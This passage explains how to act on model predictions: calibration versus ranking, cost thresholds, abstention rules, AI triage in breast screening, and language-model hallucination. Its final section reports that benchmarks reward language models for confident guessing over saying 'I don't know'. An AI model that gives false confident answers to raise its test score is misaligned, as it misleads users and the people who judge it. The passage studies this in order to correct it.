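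Their two examples show why the range is so wide. In the first, the model gives every case 50% when the true frequency is 55%. A user who gains 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one has a threshold of 50%. If she guesses "no" at an estimate of exactly 50%, she is right 45% of the time instead of 55%, and so loses 0.10. In the second, the estimates are spread evenly between 5% and 100%, and each is 5 points too high. For any one threshold, the error changes the decision only in the few cases with estimates just above it, so the loss is at most about 0.0026.

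### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only rules that use the estimate alone, and it does not guarantee that the estimate is informative. It also applies to the base-rate model, which gives every case the same probability.

Feng and colleagues describe a miscalibrated forecaster whose forecasts are at least as good as a calibrated forecaster's for every decision, and often better. In their example, it rains on half of all days, and the calibrated forecaster always says 50%. The miscalibrated forecaster says 0% or 100% on 99% of days and is right every time on those days. On the remaining days, it says 49% when the true frequency is 51%, or 51% when the true frequency is 49%.

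Larger errors can cancel this advantage. The doubled sepsis model gives an 80% risk to 100 patients, of whom only 39 fall ill. Suppose a doctor is considering a dangerous treatment with a risk threshold of 70%. If she trusts the doubled model, she treats all 100, and the net benefit is −103 per 1,000 patients, compared with 0 if she uses the base-rate model and treats nobody.

The theorem also assumes that the payoff depends only on the action and the outcome. In Elkan's card payment example, it also depends on the size of the payment. Suppose a model gives each payment in a mixed group of $100 and $1,000 payments a 3% chance of fraud, and 3% of the group are fraudulent, so the model is calibrated for the group. If the true rates are 1% for the small payments and 5% for the large ones, the bank will wrongly approve the large ones, because 3% is below the threshold of about 4% for refusing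 them. With Elkan's figures, approving a large payment loses $31 on average, compared with $18 for refusing it.

According to Höltgen, if the estimates are calibrated within each set of cases with the same stakes, a policy's expected total payoff equals the total it actually produces, so the policy with the highest expected payoff is the best one. A bank should therefore check its estimates separately for large and small payments before applying different thresholds to them.

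### When a ranking is enough

A ranking is enough for the nurse with 100 visits if each visit to a patient with sepsis does equal good, and if she will make all 100 whatever the patients' risk. The developer can then focus on how well the model ranks patients and ignore calibration.

Both conditions can fail. Suppose one patient has a 20% risk and would gain 5 units from an early visit if she had sepsis, while another has a 40% risk and would gain 2 units. The expected gains are 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the nurse should see the first patient, but a ranking by risk puts the second patient first. The nurse can't reliably correct for this by multiplying each gain by a score if the scores are only in the right order. If the model reported the squares of the probabilities, 0.04 and 0.16, the products would be 0.20 and 0.32, and the nurse would still choose the second patient.

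Capacity also usually changes eventually. The sepsis model's top 100 patients include about 40 who will develop sepsis, and the next 100 include about 20. A manager deciding whether to hire a second nurse needs to know how many cases are in that next 100. A ranking doesn't provide this number, although the hospital could estimate it from past outcomes.

### When to train for one decision

The main argument against estimating probabilities is that it may be harder than the task requires. Vapnik (1999), in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, advises anyone with limited data to "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step". He is arguing against density estimation, which means estimating how the inputs are distributed within each class. He calls this problem ill-posed, meaning that small errors in the data can cause large errors in the answer.

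Vapnik's example is a rule for separating two groups whose measurements follow normal distributions. The general approach is to estimate each group's averages and how all the measurements vary together. With *n* measurements, the resulting rule has *n*(*n* + 3)/2 coefficients, or 33,152 if *n* is 256. Vapnik reports that this rule seldom succeeds in practice when there are many measurements. Statisticians usually use a linear rule instead, with only about *n* coefficients, even when they know the best rule is not linear.

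This argument against probabilities is weaker than it may seem, because logistic regression estimates the probability of the outcome without estimating any densities, the step that worried Vapnik most. The principle still has some force, because a probability has to be right at every level of risk, while a label only requires each case to be on the correct side of one threshold. Vapnik later worked on estimating probabilities directly. *Supervised learning with probabilistic morphisms and kernel mean embeddings*, a 2023 paper on the theory of learning, notes that in 2019 he and Izmailov treated machine learning as the problem of estimating a conditional probability, rather than of finding the function with the smallest loss. In lecture slides, Vapnik (2020) describes this problem as ill-posed too.

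Training for a single threshold helps most when the model is too simple to represent the true pattern of risk. Suppose that another hospital also has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom develop sepsis, but its software can use only one yes-or-no question about each patient. The developer can choose between two questions. As in the two clinics above, a miss counts as much as nine false alarms where the threshold is 10%, and as much as one where it is 50%.

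| Question | Patients answering yes | Of these, with sepsis | Total cost at a 10% threshold | Total cost at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is lactate high? | 100 | 60 | 400 | 80 |
| Is breathing rapid? | 300 | 90 | 300 | 100 |

A model using either question alone gives calibrated estimates, which are 60% and 4.4% for lactate and 30% and 1.4% for breathing. Training a probability model in the usual way, by minimising squared error or logarithmic loss, would select the lactate question. That suits a hospital with a threshold of 50%. A hospital with a threshold of 10% would do better to train the model to minimise the loss from the hospital's own decisions, which would select the breathing question and reduce that loss by a quarter. The conflict arises only because the model is limited to one question. A model that used both could do at least as well as either single-question model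 at every threshold.

The same thing happens with linear classifiers, which divide cases with a straight boundary. Moving the threshold shifts the boundary without turning it, but the best boundaries for different cost ratios may point in different directions. Bach, Heckerman and Horvitz (2006), in *Considering Cost Asymmetry in Learning Classifiers*, measured how much this matters for support vector machines. On 11 datasets and for 1,000 possible cost ratios, they compared moving the threshold of one trained classifier with choosing from classifiers trained at many cost ratios, whose thresholds they could also move.

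On an artificial dataset in which each class formed separate clusters, the wider choice gave significantly lower costs at 25.8% of the cost ratios and was never significantly worse. It also gave lower costs at some ratios on seven of the other datasets, but made no significant difference on the remaining three. Retraining therefore helps on some datasets and not others, so a developer has to test whether it does.

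Training at exactly the known cost ratio was often a mistake. On a dataset called Twonorm, moving the threshold after training gave significantly lower costs at 91.3% of the ratios. At the ratio with the largest gap, the cost fell from 37.0 to about 1.5 on the paper's scale. Bach and colleagues explain that the real cost of errors is hard to optimise, so learning methods minimise a smoother substitute, which can favour a different boundary. When one error is far worse than the other, their analysis suggests training with a less extreme ratio than the real one. A developer who knows the costs should therefore try several training ratios and choose the one with the lowest real cost on held-out cases.

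A label trained in this way can be the better product when the decision is permanent and automatic and has one known cost. If the costs might change, the developer has to weigh the gain against having to retrain each time they do. A more flexible probability model may remove the need to choose, if there is enough data to train it.

### Forecast skill and decision skill

A forecast can score well overall and still be the wrong choice for a particular decision. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (December 2025, revised 2026), Raeth and Ludwig compared the standard physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model, on forecasts of European weather up to 15 days ahead. For every forecast in 2021, each system produced 50 possible versions of the coming weather, so a user could estimate the chance of frost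 by counting the versions with frost.

The researchers simulated three kinds of user, each of whom chose the action with the lowest expected cost:

- A farmer decides whether to protect a crop from frost. The temperature that kills the crop ranges from −4°C to 4°C, depending on the plant.
- A public health agency decides whether to take measures against heat, with danger temperatures from 30°C to 38°C.
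- A wind farm promises to deliver a certain amount of power and pays a penalty if it falls short.

ArchesWeatherGen and ECMWF's system were nearly equal 15 days ahead on the standard score for temperature forecasts, which covers the whole range of temperatures. But farmers' costs differed between the two systems. With ArchesWeatherGen, costs were up to 15% lower than with ECMWF's system for hardy crops, which die only in severe cold, but up to 11% higher for crops that die in mild cold. A farmer could not have seen this from the overall scores. For heat protection 10 days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen reduced costs by up to 9% at high danger temperatures, though the overall scores were again similar.

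Raeth and Ludwig also measured the gap between the cost users expected from the forecast and the cost they actually paid. For frost, ArchesWeatherGen made this gap up to 19% smaller for hardy crops but up to 15% larger for sensitive ones. Forecasts that led to better decisions generally also predicted the cost of those decisions more accurately.

These percentages are the largest differences across many settings, and the researchers invented the cost functions because they could find no published ones. They also followed earlier comparisons in scoring the two systems against different weather records, which may explain some of the differences. The reversal between hardy and sensitive crops is still good evidence that the best forecast for every farmer can't be chosen by an overall score.

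This is probably because a decision about frost depends on the forecast's accuracy near the temperature that kills the crop, while an overall score also counts accuracy on warm nights, when no farmer would act. The results for wind power fit this explanation. The wind farm had 11 possible actions spread over the whole range of output, so errors anywhere in that range could affect the choice. The two systems differed only slightly in cost there, much as they did in their overall scores.

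## Setting a rule for when a model should abstain

A model that abstains declines to answer some cases and passes them to a person or a slower system. Abstaining is one more possible action, like repeating the blood test in the sepsis example, so a hospital can decide when the model should abstain by comparing the expected loss from each action. The same comparison applies to a chatbot that can reply that it does not know.

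### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a system that may reject a case. Suppose that an error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and abstaining costs *d*. If the most likely class has probability p_max, answering with that class has an expected cost of 1 − p_max, the chance that the answer is wrong. Answering is at least as cheap as abstaining when

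1 − p_max ≤ *d*,

which rearranges to

p_max ≥ 1 − *d*.

If abstaining is a tenth as bad as an error, the model should answer only when its top probability is at least 90%. With two classes, the top probability is never below 50%, so the model should never abstain if abstaining is more than half as bad as an error.

At *d* = 0.1, the sepsis model would answer "no sepsis" for the 780 patients with estimates of 10% or less and abstain on the other 220. Its answers would include 36 misses, so the total loss would be 36 + (220 × 0.1) = 58. Without the option to abstain, it would use a threshold of 50% and miss all 100 cases, for a total loss of 100.

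Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the abstention rate. As *d* rises, the model answers more cases, and each case it starts to answer at a given *d* has a probability *d* of being wrong. For example, when *d* passes 0.2, the sepsis model starts to answer for the 120 patients at 20%, which adds 24 expected errors. Adding up these increases gives the error rate without any labelled cases.

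The calculation relies on correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class.

### When the two errors have different costs

In medicine, a miss is usually worse than a false alarm. Suppose a miss has a loss of 200, a false alarm 20 and referral to a specialist 10. The loss for referral has to include the specialist's time, the delay and the harm from her mistakes. If *p* is the chance of disease, the expected losses are as follows.

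| Action | Expected cost | At 4% | At 12% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the patient | 200*p* | 8 | 24 | 120 |
| Treat | 20(1 − *p*) | 19.2 | 17.6 | 8 |
| Refer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Clearing has a lower expected cost than referral when 200*p* < 10, which means *p* is below 5%. Treating has a lower expected cost than referral when 20(1 − *p*) < 10, which means *p* is above 50%. The hospital should therefore refer every case between 5% and 50%. In general, the referral zone runs from C_referral / C_miss to 1 − C_referral / C_false alarm.

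Without a specialist, the threshold for treatment would be 20/220, or about 9%. At that probability, clearing and treating each have an expected cost of about 18.2, so a referral that cost more would never be worthwhile.

A single cut-off on the top probability can't reproduce this rule. The hospital should refer a patient at 7%, even though her top probability is 93% (that she is healthy), and immediately treat a patient at 60%, whose top probability is only 60%.

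With these costs, the sepsis hospital would clear the 400 patients at 2% and refer the 400 at 10% or more. The 200 patients at 5% are on the boundary, where clearing and referring have the same expected cost. The expected total cost is 7,600, compared with 9,960 if the hospital had to clear or treat everyone.

Suppose a patient's true risk is 12% but the model reports 4%. The software clears her because the expected cost of clearing her appears to be 8, less than the 10 for a referral, when it is really 24.

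### The curve of error against coverage

Many organisations can't say what an abstention costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a car's autopilot that disengages and hands control to the driver. They work instead with two quantities that anyone can count. Let *g*(*x*) be 1 if the model answers case *x* and 0 if it abstains, and let ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

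coverage = E[*g*(*x*)],

selective risk = E[ℓ × *g*(*x*)] / E[*g*(*x*)].

Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if the score ranks cases well, lowers the error rate too. Plotting one against the other gives the error-coverage curve. For the sepsis model, which always answers "no sepsis" when it answers with the likelier class, the observed outcomes give these points:

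| Answers for patients with estimates up to | Coverage | Errors | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 7 | 1.8% |
| 5% | 60% | 18 | 3.0% |
| 10% | 78% | 36 | 4.6% |
| 20% | 90% | 61 | 6.8% |
| 40% | 100% | 100 | 10.0% |

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on such a curve. A hospital can set the highest error rate it will accept and then maximize coverage. With a limit of 3%, the model would answer for 60% of patients. Or the hospital can set the coverage and then minimize the error rate. If doctors have time to review 220 patients (22%), the model must answer for the other 78%, and 4.6% of its answers will be wrong.

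The curve counts all errors equally, so a hospital that knows its costs should plot the average cost of the answers instead.

### Choosing the threshold with a guarantee

An error rate measured on a few hundred cases may be low by luck, especially if somebody tried many thresholds and kept the best. The algorithm that Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed in 2017 allows for both problems. It needs a trained model, a confidence score, a target error rate and a set of fresh labelled cases:

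1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence and set a trial threshold in the middle.
2. Count the errors among the cases above the threshold.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold, so that the model answers more cases. Otherwise try a higher one. Repeat, halving the range each time.

Suppose that the model answers *n* of the labelled cases and gets *k* wrong. The bound *b* is the error rate at which *k* or fewer errors would be very unlikely:

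Σ C(*n*, *j*) *b*^*j* (1 − *b*)^(*n*−*j*) = δ/*s*,

where the sum runs from *j* = 0 to *k*, C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases from *n*, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and *s* is the number of thresholds tried. Dividing by *s* compensates for the repeated attempts.

With 500 labelled cases, the search takes nine steps. Suppose that at one step the model answers 300 of the cases without an error, and the hospital accepts a 5% chance of failure. The equation becomes (1 − *b*)^300 = 0.05/9, so the bound is 1.7%. If the hospital had fixed that one threshold in advance, the bound would have been 1.0%.

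Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on image classifiers, with the failure chance set at 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network classified 93.5% of images correctly when it had to answer every time. With a target error of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. Coverage depended heavily on the difficulty of the task. With a target of 5%, the network answered 96% of the images in CIFAR-10 but only 44% in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The error rate on test images stayed below the bound in every run they reported.

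The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same population as the labelled ones. It also limits only the average error rate, so the rate for a particular group of patients may be much higher.

### Does abstention need calibration?

Geifman and El-Yaniv used the network's highest output as their confidence score. They pointed out that this number does not have to be a true probability, because the method uses it only to rank cases. *On discriminative learning of prediction uncertainty* also relies only on ranking. It proposes an algorithm that learns a score that orders cases by their risk of error, which is enough to construct the best rejection rule.

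The score used to rank inputs makes a large difference to the error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same classifier on ImageNet, a large image collection. The first was the classifier's highest output, and the second measured how much the output varied when they switched off random parts of the network. When the classifier answered for 60% of the images and abstained on the rest, its error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second.

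The 2026 ICLR Blogposts essay *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* uses an example to distinguish ranking from calibration. An image classifier is right half the time, and four models estimate the chance that each of its answers is correct. All but the first model divide the images into two halves.

| Reported chance of being correct | True accuracy in each half | Calibrated? | Accuracy when the classifier answers only the more confident half |
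|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every image | No division | Yes | 50%, as there is no more confident half |
| 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% | Yes | 60% |
| 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Yes | 80% |
| 90% and 70% | 80% and 20% | No | 80% |

The model that always reports 50% has the same weakness as the base-rate model for sepsis. The overconfident model in the last row works as well as the 80/20 model because it ranks the images in the same order. The ICLR Blogposts essay adds that some methods for improving calibration, such as training on softened labels, may make the ranking worse. A developer who recalibrates a model to improve its abstention could therefore make it worse.

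The same essay also contains the reply. Knowing that the overconfident model's threshold must lie between 70% and 90% requires comparing its confidence levels with the right answers. Suppose a user has no labelled images and wants 80% of the answers to be correct. The overconfident model's confidence levels of 90% and 70% average 80%, so the user lets it answer everything, and only half the answers are right. The calibrated 80/20 model's average confidence over all images is 50%, so the user can see that it should answer only the more confident half and can predict that 80% of those answers will be correct.

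A developer with plenty of labelled cases from the place where the model will work needs only a ranking of cases by confidence to set an abstention rule. The ranking determines which combinations of error and coverage are possible, and the developer can use the labelled cases to find which threshold produces each combination. Without local labels, the developer can find the right threshold only if the model's probabilities are calibrated.

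Hospitals are often short of such labels. Screening finds about six cancers in every 1,000 women, so 10,000 mammograms include only about 60 cancers. Confirming that the other women were healthy can take years of follow-up.

A developer's calibration may also not hold at a new hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google tried its mammography system live at 12 British sites, the scores had shifted enough that the threshold needed resetting. Other systems produce scores that should not be read as probabilities. According to *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, recalling every woman with a score of 10, the top of one system's scale, would mean recalling about 10% of women, two to four times the normal rate.

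### Abstention in breast screening

In European screening programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, and the great majority show no cancer. An early study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, measured the effect of not reading the mammograms with the lowest model scores. A low threshold would have cut the reading by 17% and left 1% of the mammograms with cancer unread. A higher threshold would have cut the reading by 47% and left 7% of the mammograms with cancer unread.

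Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied abstention in routine use. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software gives each examination a score from 0 to 1 and has two thresholds:

- Below the lower threshold, it tags the examination "normal" in the radiologist's worklist.
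- Above the upper threshold, it activates a "safety net". If the radiologist judges the examination unsuspicious, an alert appears with the suspicious region marked, and the radiologist can keep or change the decision.
- Between the two thresholds, it offers no opinion.

The developers set both thresholds on separate past data from German screening, aiming to tag about 60% of examinations as normal and to trigger the safety net for 1.5%. In the study, the software tagged 56.7% as normal and triggered the safety net for 1.5%, so it abstained on about 42%. This didn't require calibrated probabilities, because the developers had representative data for setting the thresholds.

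Radiologists who used the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3, which could be due to chance. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Among the 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the software group, radiologists still found 20 cancers, about one in 7,700.

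Radiologists in PRAIM were not randomly assigned to use the software. They chose whether to use it for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some used it to read the examinations tagged normal and switched to their old program for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this by weighting the examinations according to the software's prediction and the radiologists who read them. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive, so some of the gain may be overdiagnosis.

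The radiologists in PRAIM read every examination, including the ones tagged normal. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged ones, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. But they could count only the cancers that somebody had found, and they did not yet have figures for interval cancers, which appear between screenings.

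A Swedish randomised trial, MASAI, has since supplied such figures for a more cautious design. The software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 with standard double reading, among 105,934 randomised women. This is good evidence that a score can safely be used to decide how many people read a mammogram, but because a radiologist read every one, the trial doesn't show that any can safely go unread.

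Evidence for leaving some mammograms unread by humans comes mostly from simulations. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies of about a million examinations. In studies where software decided which examinations needed human readers, detection was about the same as with conventional reading, recalls were 11% lower, and the number of initial readings fell by 44% to 70%. Only two of the 13 studies followed patients forward in time, while the rest simulated screening with old records. One study used the Youden index to choose its threshold on the same cases it used to measure performance, which tends to make performance look better than it is.

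### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives every referral the same penalty, but an expert may also do poorly on some of the cases the model often gets wrong. Suppose the model is right on 60% of the cases with one score, and a radiologist is right on 55% of them. For cases with a second score, the model is right on 85% and the radiologist on 95%. A rule based only on the model's confidence would refer the first group before the second, even though referring the first group lowers accuracy and referring the second raises it.

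In learning to defer, developers use past cases to find where the expert does better than the model. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) built such a system, CoDoC, and described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2023. Training CoDoC requires the diagnostic model's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed outcome for each past case. The system doesn't use the image, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product without access to the product's inner workings.

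For each score, CoDoC estimates how much deferring to the clinician would change the share of diseased patients caught and the share of healthy patients cleared. It combines the two changes using a weight the hospital chooses, and defers where the total is positive. Because there are few past cases with cancer, it also smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. This method worked better than searching directly for the best thresholds when there were fewer than 1,000 training cases, and the two methods gave nearly identical results on large datasets.

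The researchers tested CoDoC on the mammograms of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. CoDoC either accepted the model's answer or deferred to the usual process of two readers and an arbitrator. It correctly cleared 96.9% of healthy women, compared with 96.1% for the usual process alone, and caught about the same share of cancers. The number of human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman.

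Deferral did not help everywhere. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using records from 23,954 people in Dhaka. For three of the systems, CoDoC increased the share of people correctly cleared by between 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points over the software alone. It did not significantly improve the two strongest. The researchers then allowed the deferral rule up to ten separate zones and trained it on the test cases themselves. This should have made the rule look better than it could be in practice, but it still gained almost nothing. The two systems were much more accurate than the radiologists, and their scores did not identify the cases where a radiologist would have been right and the software wrong. A hospital can run the same check before it pays for a referral service.

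The person who receives an uncertain case can still use the model's findings to decide it. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* compared several arrangements and found that AUROC rose from 0.83 for unaided radiologists to 0.88 when the final decision in uncertain cases combined the positive findings of the radiologist and the software.

### Abstention that falls unevenly

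CoDoC deferred more often for women over 70, although it had no information about age. The diagnostic model raised more false alarms than the radiologist in this group, so sending these women to a radiologist was the better choice. Deferral recovered much of the lost accuracy. But if a referral means another appointment or weeks of waiting, older women will face this more often.

A worse problem arises when the confidence score ranks cases well in one group and badly in another. In this invented example, the model answers only the half of the cases in each group with the higher confidence scores.

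| Group | Patients | Accuracy when the model answers everyone | Accuracy when it answers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 800 | 80% | 95% |
| Minority | 200 | 75% | 75% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 79% | 91% |

Overall accuracy rises by 12 points, but accuracy for the minority does not improve, and the gap between the groups grows from 5 points to 20. A stricter threshold for the minority would not help, because the score does not indicate which of the model's answers for them are wrong. The hospital would have to find a better score or send all minority patients to a doctor. It can discover the problem only by measuring coverage and error separately in each group.

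Some abstention happens before a model produces any score. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested 17 ways of using one system in a Scottish screening service. Their main design combined simulated replacement of some second readings with extra human review of suspicious cases, and could have found 10.4% more cancers with up to 31% less reading. But the software did not read 10.4% of the examinations because they met its exclusion criteria. As de Vries and colleagues note, the gains do not apply to these women and would be smaller if averaged over everyone who came for screening.

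The evidence from breast screening is fairly reassuring for the groups that researchers have checked. In PRAIM, estimated detection rose by 12% to 23% in every subgroup by age, breast density and screening round, although three of the six confidence intervals included no change. The study of Google's system found no systematic demographic disparities.

### Readers left with the hard cases

When software removes the easy cases, the people who read the rest may judge them differently. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read 758 old Swedish mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, without being told the proportion. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. The study's radiologists caught 81% and cleared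 only 67%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and unconsciously lowered their threshold for suspicion. The readers also could not see earlier images or medical histories, which may have contributed to the difference.

Lowering the threshold makes sense on a list like that. Per 1,000 women, half of them with cancer, the change would catch 100 more cancers and raise 155 more false alarms. A real triage system produces a list with a much smaller share of women with cancer. In PRAIM's software group, removing the examinations tagged normal would have raised the share of women with detected cancer from 0.6% to 1.6%. If readers changed their behaviour as much on that list, they would catch about three more cancers per 1,000 women and raise about 305 more false alarms. They would probably change it less, but we can't tell how much from a list that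 is half cancers.

Simulations leave this effect out. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that theirs assume a changed workload does not affect the readers. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) point out in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that CoDoC was tested only on historical data. The tests therefore relied on opinions that clinicians had given when they were also reading the easy cases.

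The rule for abstaining also changes when the specialists who read referred cases change, because the cost of a referral includes their mistakes. If that cost rises from 10 to 15 in the earlier example, the hospital should refer patients with probabilities between 7.5% and 25%, instead of between 5% and 50%. It can find the new cost by recording how often the specialists are right about the cases referred to them.

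## Getting language models to say they do not know

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can abstain by replying "I don't know". It often gives a confident false answer instead, which researchers call a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

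Part of the cause is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it has barely seen. According to Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on such questions, but the researchers argue that this mostly fails because the tests developers use to judge their models reward guessing.

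### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

Abstaining scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever *p*, the probability of being right, is above zero. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is higher than that of saying "I don't know."

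Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. One abstains on the remaining 400, while the other guesses and gets 40 of them right. The guessing model scores 640 and the abstaining model 600, even though the guessing model gave 360 false answers. A developer who keeps whichever model scores higher will keep the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its marking guide than a fair answer that contains falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that new hallucination tests will change much while the main leaderboards reward guessing.

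### Confidence targets

Their remedy is to change the marking of the existing tests and to announce the new marking in each question. The instructions give a confidence target *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score of an answer is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*, so answering is better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above the target. This is Chow's rule again, with the penalty for abstaining equal to 1 − *t* times the penalty for an error.

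With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 under plain grading, but 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 under the new rule, so the model should abstain. With a target of 0.5, the penalty falls to 1 point and the expected score is 0.2, so the model should answer. At the 0.75 target, the guesser in the example above would score 640 − 360 × 3 = −440, while the cautious model would still score 600.

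Some school examinations already penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in advance, including several Indian entrance tests and older versions of the American SAT. Earlier hallucination tests also penalised errors, but usually without telling the model how much. Kalai and colleagues think stating the penalty matters, because otherwise each developer has to guess how cautious a model should be, and no model can be best for every penalty. If the question states the penalty, one model can do well at all of them by becoming more cautious as the penalty rises. An auditor can check whether a model does this by asking the same questions with several different penalties and counting the errors at each.

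The rule treats all wrong answers as equally bad, but they seldom are. A wrong date of birth and a wrong drug dose would lose the same number of points unless somebody set a different target for each. A model also needs a usable estimate of *p* to follow the rule.

### Where the probability comes from

Developers have four main ways to get such an estimate.

| Source | What it measures | Main weakness |
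|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How likely the model is to write these words | Often close to 1 whether or not the answer is right |
| Stated confidence | The number the model writes when asked how sure it is | Changes with the wording of the request |
| Agreement among repeated answers | How consistently the model gives the same answer | High for errors that the model repeats |
| Trained predictor of correctness | How often similar answers were right in the training data | Less reliable on unfamiliar subjects |

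A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Averaging these probabilities over an answer gives a confidence score and takes almost no extra computation. But "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer with different token probabilities. The scores also become less useful when a model reasons in writing first, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model states it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that token probabilities separated right from wrong answers to mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than chance. The AUROC was much better, at 0.72, on questions about supplied paragraphs, but the scores were still far too high to use as probabilities. The problem may grow with model size, as *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence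 Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that token-based confidence often approaches 1 in larger instruction-tuned models, which have extra training in following requests.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number is easy, but the results vary widely. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to two models from different families. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, but one model gave only nine wrong answers and the other eight. When the researchers reworded the confidence question without changing its meaning, stated confidence in the same answers moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. With a threshold of 0.8, this reversed between 4% and 9% of the decisions to answer or abstain.

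Small models are worse at reporting their confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), an audit of five models from the Qwen2.5 family, found that confidence scores from slightly different prompts were almost uncorrelated. The scores looked well calibrated only because they clustered near the models' overall accuracy. They ranked cases poorly, like the base-rate model for sepsis.

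In the third method, a developer asks the model the same question several times and counts how often the answers match. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the computation, and someone has to decide when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. In the audit of Qwen2.5 models, agreement distinguished easy from hard questions about twice as well as stated confidence did. Meyer and colleagues found the opposite, with AUROCs of only 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. They drew three extra answers per question, which allows only four levels of agreement, so a larger sample might have done better. But in six of the 17 errors, all three extra answers supported the wrong one, a problem that more samples would not fix.

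A trained predictor learns from past answers marked right or wrong. It can be a second language model that reads the question and the answer, or a probe, which is a simple formula applied to the first model's internal activations. These predictors can be accurate on familiar material, but it is hard to tell what they have learned. For most of the factual tests in the Qwen2.5 audit, a classifier given only the words of the question did as well as a probe at predicting whether a model's answers would disagree. The probe may have learned only which kinds of question tend to be hard.

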